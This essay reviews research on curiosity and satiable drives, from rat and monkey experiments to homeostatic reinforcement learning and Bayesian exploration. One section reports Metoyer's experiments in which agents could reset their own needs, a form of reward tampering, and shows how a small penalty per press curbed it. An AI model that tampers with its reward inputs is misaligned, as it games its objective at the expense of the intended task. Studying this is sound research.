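Deci and Ryan (2000) base their *self-determination theory* on three psychological needs, for competence, for relatedness (a sense of belonging) and for autonomy. Deci's experiments in the early 1970s suggest that feeling competent doesn't remove the desire for more competence. He rewarded people for doing interesting tasks, then watched what they did when they were free to choose. Praise that made people feel more competent kept them interested in the task, whereas a need that worked like hunger would have left them less interested once it was met. Rewards that felt controlling lowered their interest. Experiments this short can't show that such interest never fades.

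### What the animals tired of

Theories in which curiosity about each object can be satisfied explain rats' behavior in mazes well. A rat that has just taken one arm of a T-shaped maze tends to take the other arm on its next run. Montgomery had shown that rats alternate between places rather than turns, and Murray Glanzer, in *Stimulus satiation* (1953), attributed the effect to the rat's tiring of what it has just seen. When he kept rats longer in the arm they had chosen, they became more likely to pick the other one next time. Waiting outside the maze usually made them less likely to switch. The rats alternated whether both arms held food or neither did.

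The longer Glanzer's rats spent in the first arm, the more they favoured the second, so they had evidently tired of the first arm but not of exploring. Nissen's rats crossed the electrified grid less and less often, but this is harder to interpret because they had only one box to explore. If Nissen had put in a new box after fifteen minutes and the crossings had recovered, he would have known that the rats were tired of the old box. If the crossings had stayed low, the rats might have been tired of exploring or of the electric shocks.

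It is also hard to separate tiring of particular surroundings from tiring of exploration itself. Montgomery found in 1953 that when rats lost interest in one set of surroundings, they also explored similar ones less. A rat that has been through ten similar boxes may therefore barely look at the eleventh, and an experimenter who tested it only with boxes could easily conclude that it had lost its curiosity. After a rest, some of the interest in the old surroundings comes back, but seldom all of it.

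Monkeys kept going for longer. Butler and Harlow reported in 1954 that most of their monkeys kept opening the door of the closed box for many hours without slowing down. But people and other monkeys were moving about in the laboratory outside, so the view kept changing, and even an animal that tires quickly of each sight could have watched it all day.

Harlow's puzzles make a better test because they stayed the same. His 1950 paper dealt with both the learning and the satiation of puzzle-solving, and Ryan and colleagues report that the monkeys' exploratory behaviour often persisted without reinforcement and lacked the usual marks of drive reduction. A monkey that has opened a set of fastenings many times has little left to find out about them. Berlyne's theory and Loewenstein's both imply that it should stop. White's theory can explain why it continues, since the fastenings still move every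 time the monkey pulls them. (It may also just like handling things. Rats, which have less useful paws, lost interest in their mazes sooner.)

The appetite for looking may still have a limit. In 1957 Butler found that monkeys opened the door more often the longer they had gone without anything to see. Hebb described a similar pattern in the isolated students, who were comfortable for several hours and then felt a growing need for stimulation. An appetite that increases with deprivation presumably decreases with supply, so it may well be possible to have looked enough for one day. Zuckerman, in *Theoretical Background*, notes that theorists of the 1950s traced curiosity to novel stimuli or tensions in the brain, and hunger to bodily deficits that arise in cycles. Butler's result suggests that curiosity is somewhat cyclical too.

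There is good evidence that animals tire of particular things, and fair evidence that their general wish for stimulation rises and falls. The claims that curiosity grows as people satisfy it, or that it has no resting level, depend mainly on White's and Maslow's theories. To test them, an experiment would have to supply new and interesting things faster than the animal used them up, then see whether it stopped exploring anyway.

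### Sharing the day with hunger

Animals often eat and drink before they explore, as they would if bodily needs simply came first. Macmillan's *Optimum Arousal* mentions well-fed animals that leave their shelter to look around, and Ryan and colleagues describe a 1955 experiment in which Montgomery's rats, which lacked nothing, preferred a maze to returning to their nest. That preference must have depended on the kind of maze, since Montgomery also found that rats resisted leaving the home cage for an elevated runway.

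But hungry rats in a new cage sometimes finish exploring it before they eat. Hebb also mentions unpublished work at McGill by Mahut and Havelka, who offered rats a short, direct path to food and a longer, variable one on which they had to search for it. The rats very often took the longer path. They got their meal either way, so this shows a mixture of the two motives rather than curiosity overriding hunger, but the detour delayed the food and used energy.

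Most of these results would follow if the animal simply acted on whichever urge is stronger at the moment. Suppose a hungry rat has an urge to eat of 5, and a new cage gives it an urge to explore of 8. It explores first. As the cage becomes familiar, the urge to explore drops to 4, and the rat goes to the food. Once it has eaten, its urge to eat is close to 0, so even weak curiosity is enough to make it explore again. The numbers are only illustrative, but under this rule a rat can explore before eating without valuing exploration more than food.

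Hunger makes animals restless, so researchers have had trouble measuring how much it reduces exploration. *Human Motivation* describes a 1969 study in which Collier deprived rats of food and counted the turns of a running wheel. The hungrier the rats were, the more they ran. A running wheel contains nothing to discover, so the turns measure activity rather than curiosity. In a maze, the two are hard to tell apart, which may partly explain why Montgomery and other experimenters got opposite results with hungry rats.

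The psychological evidence gives reasonable support to the idea that satiable needs can exist beside a motive with no obvious end. Montgomery's rats stopped eating when they were full and then explored the maze. Curiosity affected what they did after eating, but it didn't keep them eating longer. Such an animal can have enough food but is never fully satisfied, at least while it is awake and has somewhere new to go.

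The arrangement also depends on bodily needs being able to interrupt curiosity. In White's account, animals act on the competence motive in their spare time and stop when something urgent happens. Fear and fatigue also stop a rat from exploring, and a rat that ignored its bodily needs, fear and fatigue would soon die. Every animal in these experiments eventually got hungry or tired, so none of them could show what open-ended curiosity does when nothing interrupts it.

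## Drive reduction as a reward for learning agents

About forty years after psychologists gave up on Hull's equations, the computational neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin (2014) revived his central idea, that reward is a fall in drive. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* replaced Hull's formula for habit with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning explains how an agent can learn a long sequence of actions, but somebody has to decide what the reward is. Models of homeostasis can supply one because they explain what a hungry animal needs, but they don't explain how it learns to get food in a place where the food moves around.

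### Drive as a distance

Keramati and Gutkin treat each need as a coordinate. Suppose the robot has to keep both its charge and its motor temperature near a set point. Its condition is then a point on a plane, with charge along one axis and temperature along the other, and somewhere on that plane is the spot where it needs nothing. Drive is the distance from that spot:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

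Here h₁ is the current level of the first need and h₁* is its set point, and the constants n and m control how quickly drive grows with distance. The reward for a step is the drive before it minus the drive after it:

r = D(before) − D(after)

When n and m are both 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. A robot that is 3 units short of charge and 4 degrees too hot has a drive of 5. If it fills its battery without cooling down, its drive falls to 4 and it earns 1 point. If its motor had been at the right temperature, the same charge would have reduced its drive from 3 to 0 and earned 3 points. Relieving one need is therefore less rewarding when another is urgent, much as hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals.

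If n is larger than m, the same amount of food also gives a hungrier animal more reward. If n is 4 and m is 2, one unit of food gives a reward of 5 to an animal that is 3 units short, but only 1 to an animal that is 1 unit short.

### Why collecting this reward keeps the body stable

Call the drive at the start D₀, the drive after one step D₁, and so on. The discounted return is

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

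Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁ has a minus sign when the robot arrives at that level and a plus sign when it leaves, but by then γ has shrunk it slightly. Collecting the terms gives

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change the drive it starts with, so it can raise its return only by lowering its later drives. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that, when the discount factor γ is below 1, the policy that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points.

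Suppose the robot starts with a drive of 4 and γ is 0.9. If its first action takes it to the set point, it earns 4 points. If it waits two steps first, those points are discounted to 3.24, a loss of 0.76. The second formula gives the same loss, since 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 4) = 0.76.

Without discounting, a robot would lose nothing by waiting. Even if it first let its drive climb to 100, it would finish with 4 points, because it would lose 96 on the way up and gain 100 on the way down. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future at all. That seems too strong, because the problem comes from rewarding changes in drive. An agent that lost points at every step in proportion to its current drive would have a reason to hurry even without discounting, at least if its lifetime had a fixed length. Still, rewarding changes may make learning easier. In *Embodiment Perspective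 of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared homeostatic rewards and found that the one based on the difference in drive worked best.

### What the new version explains

In Hull's theory, animals learn by relieving a deficit, so it was hard to see why an animal without a deficit would create one. Rats do this when they learn to prepare for a drug. Keramati and Gutkin cite an experiment in which rats received a signal and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, every day for eight days. Their temperature fell well below normal on the first day but barely fell by the eighth. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the signal without the ethanol, and the rats became too warm because they had learned to heat themselves in advance.

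In the simulated version, the agent can start warming itself at the signal or do nothing. Warming lowers its reward at first by pushing its temperature above the set point for a while, but the ethanol then does less damage. When the agent adds up the discounted gains and losses over the following day, warming gives the higher total.

This partly solves a problem raised in the argument about exploration, that a rat entering a new maze seems to raise its own drive. An agent that learns about later consequences can accept a higher drive now if the trip prevents a worse shortage later. But it still needs some expectation that the trip will help, and Butler's monkeys got only a view from their window. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that they can't explain rewards, such as novelty, that aren't tied to a regulated bodily variable.

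The theory explains the appeal of saccharin better, because Keramati and Gutkin suppose that an animal calculates the reward of food or water from its taste, before digestion changes anything in the body. They test this idea against an experiment with thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. The animals that received water in the mouth pecked the yellow key more and more, then slowed down. Those that received it in the stomach never learned to use the key, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well.

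The simulated agents do the same. They peck more because they learn that the yellow key gives water, then less because they have had enough. They learn nothing from a delivery they can't taste.

On this account, hungry rats work for saccharin because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. Keramati and Gutkin say such estimates could be learned or evolved. A learned estimate should fall as saccharin repeatedly fails to supply energy, but the hungry rats in the 1950 experiment kept working for it. The explanation is therefore more convincing if the estimate evolved.

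### Did these agents explore?

In one simulation, Keramati and Gutkin gave an agent a single internal variable that it could raise or lower by 1 at each step. It started 30 units from the set point, with no prior knowledge and choosing at random. Whenever it moved further away it lost reward, so it became less likely to do so again. Over a million steps it never got more than 40 units from the set point. None of 100,000 similar agents got further than 61 units in 1,500 steps. Staying within such limits suits an animal that would die if it tried out every possible body temperature. But the agents explored only because their choices were partly random, and they explored less as they learned from the reward.

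Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal that had to learn to walk as well as to eat. It lived in a walled field with ten red and ten blue balls of food, each colour supplying a different nutrient. One ball supplied enough of its nutrient for about 670 simulation steps, or roughly 33 seconds. The reward was the reduction in drive, minus small penalties for leaning over and for effort, with no bonus for novelty.

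The animal learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turns out better than expected. PPO draws each action at random from the current policy, so the animal tried out movements without being rewarded for trying them. After up to 150 million training steps, it could walk to the food and choose the colour it was short of.

The agents were worse at noticing that things had changed. In a later test, Yoshida and colleagues turned off learning and filled the balls of both colours with the same mixture. When the mixture was mostly red nutrient, the agents ended up with too much red and too little blue. The researchers suspect that they kept collecting blue balls because that had worked in training.

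An agent can learn to search, however, if its training repeatedly punishes it for not searching. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, put food behind one of three levers, with a 1% chance of moving at every step. The right lever gave food nine times out of ten. An agent at its set point would starve in 20 steps without food. Agents with a memory that also received their last action as an input learned to try the other levers when the food moved, and they survived for long periods. Agents that did not receive their last action could survive only when the food happened to stay put, because they learned little from going hungry when they couldn't tell which lever they had just pulled.

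The agent explores without a curiosity bonus, and it can keep exploring after training because it has learned when to search. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* proposes a similar combination of homeostasis and a network's own memory as a source of active exploration. Yoshida's agents searched when food ran out, but the experiment does not show that they would look for a second source while the first still provided food.

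Having several needs can also push an agent to new places. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built a grid with four resources in different locations and compared two agents. One learned from a single combined drive, while the other had a separate learner for each need. Those learners each scored the possible actions, and the agent took the one with the highest total.

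The first agent did better with a longer initial period of partly random choices, up to 10,000 steps. The second agent had almost no such period and took one action in a hundred at random throughout, yet it did at least as well as the first agent at its best. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the learner for thirst is exposed to new places when hunger outweighs thirst in the choice of action. They did not test that explanation separately, but it is plausible for an agent whose food and water are far apart. This mechanism gives the agent no reason to explore once all four resources are familiar. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, a later version of the work, the modular design also did well in a wider range of environments.

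*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports the most varied behaviour, in a survival game called Crafter. Agents rewarded only for bodily stability learned to find food and water, attack enemies and build shelters. So homeostatic agents can explore without a curiosity bonus. They had some randomness and needs that kept coming back, and relief was usually close enough to find by accident. None of these experiments shows what happens when the only charger is far away. In their 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues add that multiple needs make the problem harder, because an agent that has just found water has to keep using it while it looks for food.

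### The ceiling on total reward

The cancellation that keeps a homeostatic agent near its set point also limits how much it can earn. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode of T steps are

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

A sum that collapses like this is called a telescoping sum. Drive is a distance, so it can't be negative, and the total can't exceed D₀. Discounting doesn't help the agent get past this limit, because the earlier formula also starts from D₀ and then only subtracts. (Potential-based shaping, a method of adding rewards without changing the best policy, relies on nearly the same cancellation.)

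Metoyer's agents had needs for exploring, grasping and opening things. Each need started at 0.5 and accounted for 0.5², or 0.25, of the 0.75 reward ceiling. Picking up a key reduced the grasping need to zero and gave the agent the full 0.25 for that need. Opening the door gave it another 0.25. Each view that the agent had not yet seen in that episode lowered the exploring need by 0.1. If the needs had not otherwise changed, the first five new views would have given rewards of 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. The exploring need would then have been zero, so a sixth new view would have given no reward.

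The needs also grew back. At 1/160 per step, one of the rates Metoyer used, the need to explore took 16 steps to regain what one new view had removed.

The ceiling on total reward disappears if the designer adds even a small reward that isn't canceled by changes in drive. In Keramati and Gutkin's model of overeating, for example, very tasty food earns a fixed bonus T in addition to the reward for reducing drive. If drive is the square of the distance from the set point, the agent settles T/(2K) above the set point, where K is the size of a mouthful. With K at 1 and T at 4, it stays 2 units above. It stops eating at that level, so it looks satiable to an observer. But each time it burns off one unit and eats another, the changes in drive cancel and it gains the bonus of 4, so its total reward can grow for as long as it lives.

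### An agent that can reset its own needs

Metoyer's ceiling also held when the agent could reset its needs to zero. The reset replaced one of the puzzle's seven actions, one that normally does nothing, and the agent could use it at any time without penalty. An agent that used it on the first step collected the whole 0.75 at once. This is a form of reward tampering in which the agent changes the inputs to the reward formula but not the formula itself. A robot could do something similar by holding a magnet to its battery gauge.

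An agent that has collected the 0.75 reward should still solve the puzzle. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 point, minus up to 0.9 for the time taken. Across 200 layouts, the shortest solution typically took 17 of the 640 allowed steps, which gives about 0.98, or 0.83 after discounting. The agent can still reset its needs on the way, and the best of the solutions Metoyer checked did so once or twice before reaching the goal.

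PPO agents didn't learn to do this. Metoyer ran the puzzle under four settings, with needs that grew at 1/160 or 1/40 per step, and with or without the usual step in which PPO rescales its learning signals to a common size. Two of the 80 runs succeeded, each under a different setting. In a second puzzle, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it.

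The failed agents wandered around until time was nearly up rather than sitting still and pressing the reset button. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Their choices were close to random. When the needs grew at the slower rate, the agents pressed the button on 6% or 10% of steps, depending on the rescaling, compared with the 14% expected from random choice. At the faster rate, they pressed it on 27% or 19%. Metoyer warns against summarising this as "PPO learns to tamper". The agents failed to learn the task, and they pressed the button more often when the needs grew faster.

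When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, their drives were very well satisfied. Their average drive was between 0.018 and 0.043, and they collected 93% to 96% of the maximum reward for relief. But their total return was around 0.7, less than half of what a good solution would have earned on the same layouts.

One likely reason is that, with the reset, the reward hardly shows the agent that the key matters. An agent that acts at random presses the button about every seven steps. At the slower growth rate, a need can rise only to about 0.04 in that time, so relieving it by picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.002 instead of 0.25.

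But losing the hints can't be the whole explanation. Agents trained on the task reward alone had no hints either, and with rescaling on they solved 11 of 20 runs. With the resettable needs added at the slower growth rate, they solved 1 of 20 on the same random seeds. Adding the satiable reward had made things worse than leaving it out. (Without rescaling, agents with only the task reward never solved the puzzle, so that comparison says nothing either way.)

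Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards for pressing overwhelm the rare reward for reaching the goal. All but 1 of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, and the median agent first did so after about 27,000 of its 2 million training steps. Yet of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had begun to learn the task and then declined. The other 70 apparently reached the goal by luck, many of them more than once, without learning much from it. These results fit the suggestion, but Metoyer did not test it directly.

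### A small price for pressing

If the agents gain so little from the reset, a small penalty might discourage it. Metoyer applied a fixed penalty per press at the slower growth rate, with rescaling on, and trained 20 agents at each penalty size.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Median episode length | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 635 steps | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 627 steps | 4.3% |
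| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 35 steps | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 22 steps | 0.0% |

Metoyer calculated the best policy exactly for a smaller, simplified version of the puzzle. It stops using the reset button once the penalty per press exceeds about 0.011, because a reset is worth little to an agent that is about to solve the puzzle anyway. At a penalty of 0.01, the best policy presses the button once and walks to the goal, but the trained agents pressed it throughout the episode and mostly failed. At 0.1, some still pressed it now and then, but all 20 learned the task.

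Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of 20 agents would solve the puzzle at a penalty of 0.1, because he expected them to keep pressing the button after it stopped being worthwhile. But they responded to the penalty much more sensibly than they had to the button that carried no penalty. The change happens somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, and Metoyer tested no values in between. The simplified puzzle also left out the exploring need, so the true break-even penalty may be somewhat higher than 0.011.

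The penalty for pressing the button did not have to outweigh the entire reward for satisfaction, which is fairly good news for a designer. A penalty of 0.1 is far below the 0.75 reward for a first press. But the designer has to know about the button to penalize pressing it.

### Repeating what doesn't pay

Agents could also go wrong without the reset. At the faster growth rate, with rescaling on, only 11 of 20 runs succeeded even without the button. In the other nine, the agents picked up the key far more often than the puzzle required, apparently dropping it and grabbing it again to relieve the grasping need. No agent got stuck like this at growth rates of 1/160 or below, but agents did in 4 of 20 runs at 1/60 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

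Repeated pick-ups make sense under a fixed bonus for each one, but they were a mistake under the homeostatic reward. While an agent kept its grasping need low, its other two needs rose almost to their maximum. In replays of agents trained at a still faster rate, the reward for relief came to between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. On every layout that Metoyer checked, solving the puzzle would have brought more reward than anything these agents did.

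Metoyer first guessed that agents fell into the habit before they had discovered the goal. To test this, Metoyer had some agents start early training in the same room as the goal. It made no difference, with 10 of 20 getting stuck compared with 9 of 20 before. The habit also didn't depend on the size of the bonus in the way Metoyer expected. Turning off the rescaling eliminated the habit in all 60 runs, but agents with only the task reward needed the rescaling to learn at all, so this is hardly a cure.

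In the second puzzle, agents also picked up the key repeatedly at first, up to a median peak of 28 times per episode at the fastest growth rate. Then they stopped, and every run succeeded. Metoyer had predicted that 12 of 20 runs would get stuck at the fastest rate. The second puzzle was easier, and PPO may have found the better policy before the habit became fixed, but the experiments don't establish this.

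Reasoning from incentives wrongly predicts the agent's behaviour in both the repeated pick-ups and the resets. Because of the ceiling, an agent can't gain unlimited reward from relieving its needs, and the calculated returns show that it should solve the puzzle. These facts describe the best policy, but PPO changes its policy gradually, according to the rewards it happens to collect, and can go millions of steps without finding the best one.

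### Satiable exploration against plain novelty

Agents with growing needs did not learn to reach the goal in fewer steps than agents whose needs stayed satisfied, although an agent that gets hungrier the longer it wanders might be expected to learn to finish sooner. Metoyer compared needs that grew at 1/160 per step with needs that never grew back, so that relieving each one was rewarded only once. The median agent first solved the puzzle after about 312,000 steps of training with growing needs, and after about 283,000 with needs that stayed satisfied. The fastest group, whose needs grew at only 1/640 per step, took about 222,000. Once they had learned, all three groups needed about 20 steps to reach the goal.

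Urgency showed no sign of an advantage, and all four of Metoyer's predictions about it failed. The satiable reward had helped mainly because the designer had attached needs to picking up keys and opening doors, the steps of the solution. That guidance is useful, but the designer has to know the solution to give it.

To see what a satiable drive to explore could do by itself, Metoyer removed the needs for grasping and opening, leaving agents with only a need for new views. Metoyer compared them with agents that received a plain novelty bonus with no set point. This bonus was 0.001 the first time an agent saw a view in an episode and shrank with each repeat in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent had seen that view.

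Plain novelty did better in seven of eight comparisons. Agents with the novelty bonus solved the puzzle in 17 of 20 runs. Agents with a slowly growing satiable need solved it in 11 of 20, and those whose need grew four times faster never solved it. Metoyer also tested the agents on a larger grid that they had not trained on, 16 squares across instead of 8, where the counts were 8, 6 and 0. The difference between 8 and 6 could easily be chance, but the novelty agents also had higher average success on both grids over the course of training.

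Satiation could weaken curiosity, because an agent that has seen enough new views gets no reward for opening the door to the next room, even when looking inside would be useful. But the two kinds of agent also differed in the size of their individual rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of satiation. Metoyer scaled the satiable need so that an agent acting at random would collect the same total reward as under the novelty bonus. Because the need's growth cancels most of the reward it produces, this required large multipliers, about 1.2 for the slow need and 7.4 for the fast one.

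The first new view then earned the agent around 0.1 points under the slow need and 0.6 under the fast one, compared with 0.001 under plain novelty. Since 0.6 is not much less than the reward for solving the whole puzzle, the fast need may have failed because its reward was too large, and a smaller one might have worked better. The slow need is the fairer comparison, and it still did worse on most measures.

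### How far the results go

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each later round of training and reported all of them. Grouped by subject, they formed 23 hypotheses, of which 14 held up. The failures included predictions about the penalty of 0.1, urgency and the second puzzle. Metoyer had also proposed a formula to predict how tempting repeated pick-ups would be from the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the bonus, but only the growth rate had the predicted effect. Metoyer also expected agents to learn the task and then abandon it for the reset button, which happened in few runs.

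Most of these doubts do not undermine the main result, because a drop from 71 successes to 2 is too large to be statistical noise, and it recurred in a second puzzle. But both puzzles are small grid worlds, and Metoyer used a single learning algorithm, PPO, with almost the same settings throughout. One PPO setting rewards randomness in the policy to stop it from settling too early. Metoyer did not vary this setting, and since the failed agents were almost completely random, a lower value might have helped some of them succeed.

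The calculations of an ideal agent's reward also assume it can see the entire grid, while the trained agents saw only a 7-by-7 patch. And the reset was always within reach, which made it unusually easy to find by accident. A robot that had to cross the building and open its casing to get at the battery gauge would stumble on the trick far less often, and would probably learn to use the charger first.

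## Exploration that comes from the goal alone

An agent trained with PPO has to come across a reward by chance before it can learn to pursue it. An agent that can reason about what it doesn't know can instead work out whether exploring is worthwhile. For example, a robot that has never been upstairs can estimate how likely it is to find a closer charger there, how much time that charger would save over the coming months, and how long the trip would take. If the expected time saved is greater than the time spent looking, the robot should go, even if it doesn't value novelty for its own sake.

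The strongest argument against curiosity bonuses is that if an agent already makes the best possible use of what it knows and what it might learn, a bonus can only leave its choices unchanged or make them worse for the task.

### Planning through one's own learning

A *Bayes-adaptive decision process* formally describes the problem such an agent faces. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) traces the idea to a 1959 paper by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba. In an ordinary decision process, the best policy depends only on the agent's current situation, because the rules of the world are fixed and the planner knows them. In the Bayes-adaptive version, the agent starts with a list of worlds it might be in and a probability for each. These probabilities are its *prior*, and it updates them by Bayes' rule as it observes more.

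The state then has to include everything the agent has observed so far. For the robot, "at the foot of the stairs with 30 units of charge" is only half of the state, and the other half is the record of every room it has entered and what it found there. The value of a state under the best policy is

V(s, h) = max over actions of the expected value of [r + γV(s′, h′)]

Here s is the physical situation, h is the history, and h′ is the history with the latest action and its result added. The average is over all worlds still possible given h. Because the formula includes h′, the agent takes into account now that it will know more later. A policy in this setting is a whole learning strategy, such as "try the left corridor, and if it's a dead end, never go back".

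*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) illustrates this with a caterpillar. (Most of the paper is about bonuses that provably leave the best strategy unchanged.) The caterpillar hatches on a weed, where every meal gives a reward of 21. There is a one-in-ten chance that meals at a nearby bush give 150; otherwise they give nothing. The caterpillar can find out which kind of bush it is only by trying to eat there, and each move between the plants reduces its reward by 5. The discount factor is 0.95.

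| Plan | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Eat at the weed forever | 420 |
| Go to the bush and stay there, whatever it offers | 280 |
| Walk back and forth forever | −100 |
| Go to the bush, try it, and return if it is empty | 600 |

The first figure is 21/(1 − 0.95). For the last one, start with a caterpillar that has just arrived at the bush and is about to take a bite. With a chance of 0.1, it eats there forever, which is worth 150/0.05, or 3,000. With a chance of 0.9, it gets nothing, pays 5 to go back and eats at the weed from then on:

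0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × (−0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 420) ≈ 637

The walk to the bush subtracts 5 and delays all this by one step, so the plan's value is −5 + 0.95 × 637, or about 600.

The first three plans are fixed in advance, and only the fourth depends on what the caterpillar finds. An agent that compares only fixed plans will choose the weed and never look, even if it has the odds right. Lidayan and colleagues use this as a model of many common learning algorithms, which choose actions as if their current beliefs would never change. The caterpillar that looks has the same beliefs and appetite, but it looks because it can foresee that what it finds may change its mind.

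The caterpillar also doesn't always go looking. With these payoffs, the trip is worthwhile only if the chance of a good bush is above about 2.8%. The choice depends on its patience too. With γ at 0.8, staying on the weed is worth 105 and looking only about 100.5, so it should stay.

### What a piece of information is worth

The *value of information* is the gain in expected return from what an agent has learned or could learn. For information that the agent already has, Lidayan and colleagues define it as

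value of information = V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)

where h₀ is the history at the start, before the agent had learned anything. Suppose somebody tells the caterpillar about the bush while it is still on the weed. Beforehand it expected 600. If the news is good, it expects 2,845, so the news is worth 2,245. If the bush is empty, it expects 420, and the news is worth −180. The caterpillar isn't worse off for hearing this, since the food was never there. On average the tip is worth 62.5, and for a perfect planner the average value of free information can't be negative.

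The value of information is different from its amount. According to *Value of Information* (2026), the concept comes from decision theorists of the 1960s and measures how much the information should improve the final action. A television that shows random pictures supplies new information all day, but watching it wouldn't change what the caterpillar does.

If the return has a maximum, no information can be worth more than that maximum minus what the agent already expects. Suppose the caterpillar has a small stomach, so no meal counts for more than 21. The maximum return is now 420, and the weed already provides it. The caterpillar still doesn't know what is in the bush, but finding out is worth nothing because nothing there could give it a higher return.

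If the weed offered only 15 per meal, the caterpillar would expect 300, so information could be worth up to 120. But at odds of one in ten, a trip to the bush would lower its expected return to about 262. If the weed had nothing to eat, staying would be worth 0 and looking would be worth about 35, so the caterpillar would set out. A planner with a satiable goal therefore explores when hungry and stays where it is when fed, unless it expects the food to run out. Montgomery's rats, which explored mazes on a full stomach, either expected to use what they learned later or had another motive.

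For some capped goals, the value of information gets close to zero without reaching it. The agent that wants one car to be red can always expect a tiny benefit from checking again for scratches. It will stop if the downside of another check outweighs that benefit, but it will keep checking if there is no downside.

### When the exploring ends

Arumugam and Singh define the *information horizon* as the longest time an agent could need to resolve its uncertainty. After that point, the best Bayes-adaptive policy is the same as the best policy for the world the agent is in.

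In *Exploration Unbound*, Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024) ask what happens if useful knowledge never runs out. They imagine a teacher who pays a student to recite the digits of π. Longer correct strings earn more, and longer wrong ones cost more. Suppose first that the pay has an upper limit. If the student's best choice one day is to recite only the digits they already know, it is also their best choice every day after, because reciting those digits teaches them nothing and so leaves the next day's decision unchanged.

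In their formal version of the game, each further correct number multiplies the pay, without limit. Arumugam and colleagues prove that an agent that stops exploring is never optimal there, and neither is one that always explores. For one setting of the pay and the penalties, they conjecture that over long periods the best agent spends half its time on each. So an agent can have a reason to explore forever without any curiosity, if its goal has no upper limit. (Their result for limited pay assumes that the digits stay the same. In a building where people move the chargers, even a robot with a capped goal will have to check again now and then.)

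In a simpler case, one of several boxes holds a prize. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), the agent can either check a box, which multiplies the eventual reward by γ, or commit to a box and finish. The best rule is to keep checking the most likely box until the chance that one box holds the prize is higher than γ, then commit to that box. Suppose the chances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If γ is 0.5, the agent should commit to the first box immediately. If γ is 0.9, it should check first, which raises its expected reward from 0.6 to about 0.86. Once it has found the prize, it has no reason to check another box.

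Qwen3-8B, a small language model, could follow this rule when Ding and colleagues gave it the probabilities. They also tested more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether to look up a fact or check a file's format before answering. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not teach the model to weigh the downside of checking against its uncertainty in these tasks, but giving it estimated probabilities helped.

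### Training on reward alone

An agent might also learn to explore without doing any of these calculations, if it trains on many tasks where exploring increases reward. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) tested this on three-armed bandits, which are like three slot machines with unknown odds. The odds changed after a random number of rounds, 30 on average. A language model with 3 billion parameters read the record of recent rounds and learned to predict the reward for each arm. It always chose the arm with the highest predicted reward and received no bonus for trying anything new.

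On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the odds scores 1, the model scored 0.704. Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible payout for each arm based on the results so far and plays the arm with the highest draw, scored 0.614. Both scored lower when the odds changed more often, but the model still scored higher than Thompson sampling.

| Average rounds before the odds change | Trained model | Thompson sampling |
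|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 |

The model's score also depended on how much history it could hold. It was 0.792 with room for 256 tokens and −0.052 with room for 32. In a small grid world with holes to avoid and a goal to find, removing either the repetition or most of the memory reduced the score from 0.670 to about zero.

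Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without recurring tasks or memory, as the planning argument predicts, but their scores are indirect evidence for this. When the odds change every round, no strategy can beat random play, so we can't tell from a score near zero whether the model was exploring. Likewise, a model that forgets its results can't benefit from exploring. The agents' behavior is better evidence. In the bandits, the model's choices were varied at first and became more predictable as it gained experience. In the grid world, agents visited many squares early on and later kept to paths that led to the goal, though some never found it and some wasted time walking into walls.

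The training data also came from random actions rather than from the agents themselves, and the researchers filled the model's memory with random play before each test. The experiment shows that a policy trained only on reward can explore a new task, but not that a reward-driven learner would have found the experience it needed to learn such a policy.

One result doesn't fit the planning explanation. When Rentschler and Roberts made the model value only the current round, it had no reason to gather information for later, yet it explored about as well as before in the bandits. They suggest that its predictions varied somewhat like random draws from its beliefs, so picking the highest one was roughly Thompson sampling. In the grid world, valuing later episodes raised the score from 0.408 to 0.670. Planning for future benefit probably contributed there, but the exploration in the bandits may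 have been a lucky side effect of how the model makes predictions.

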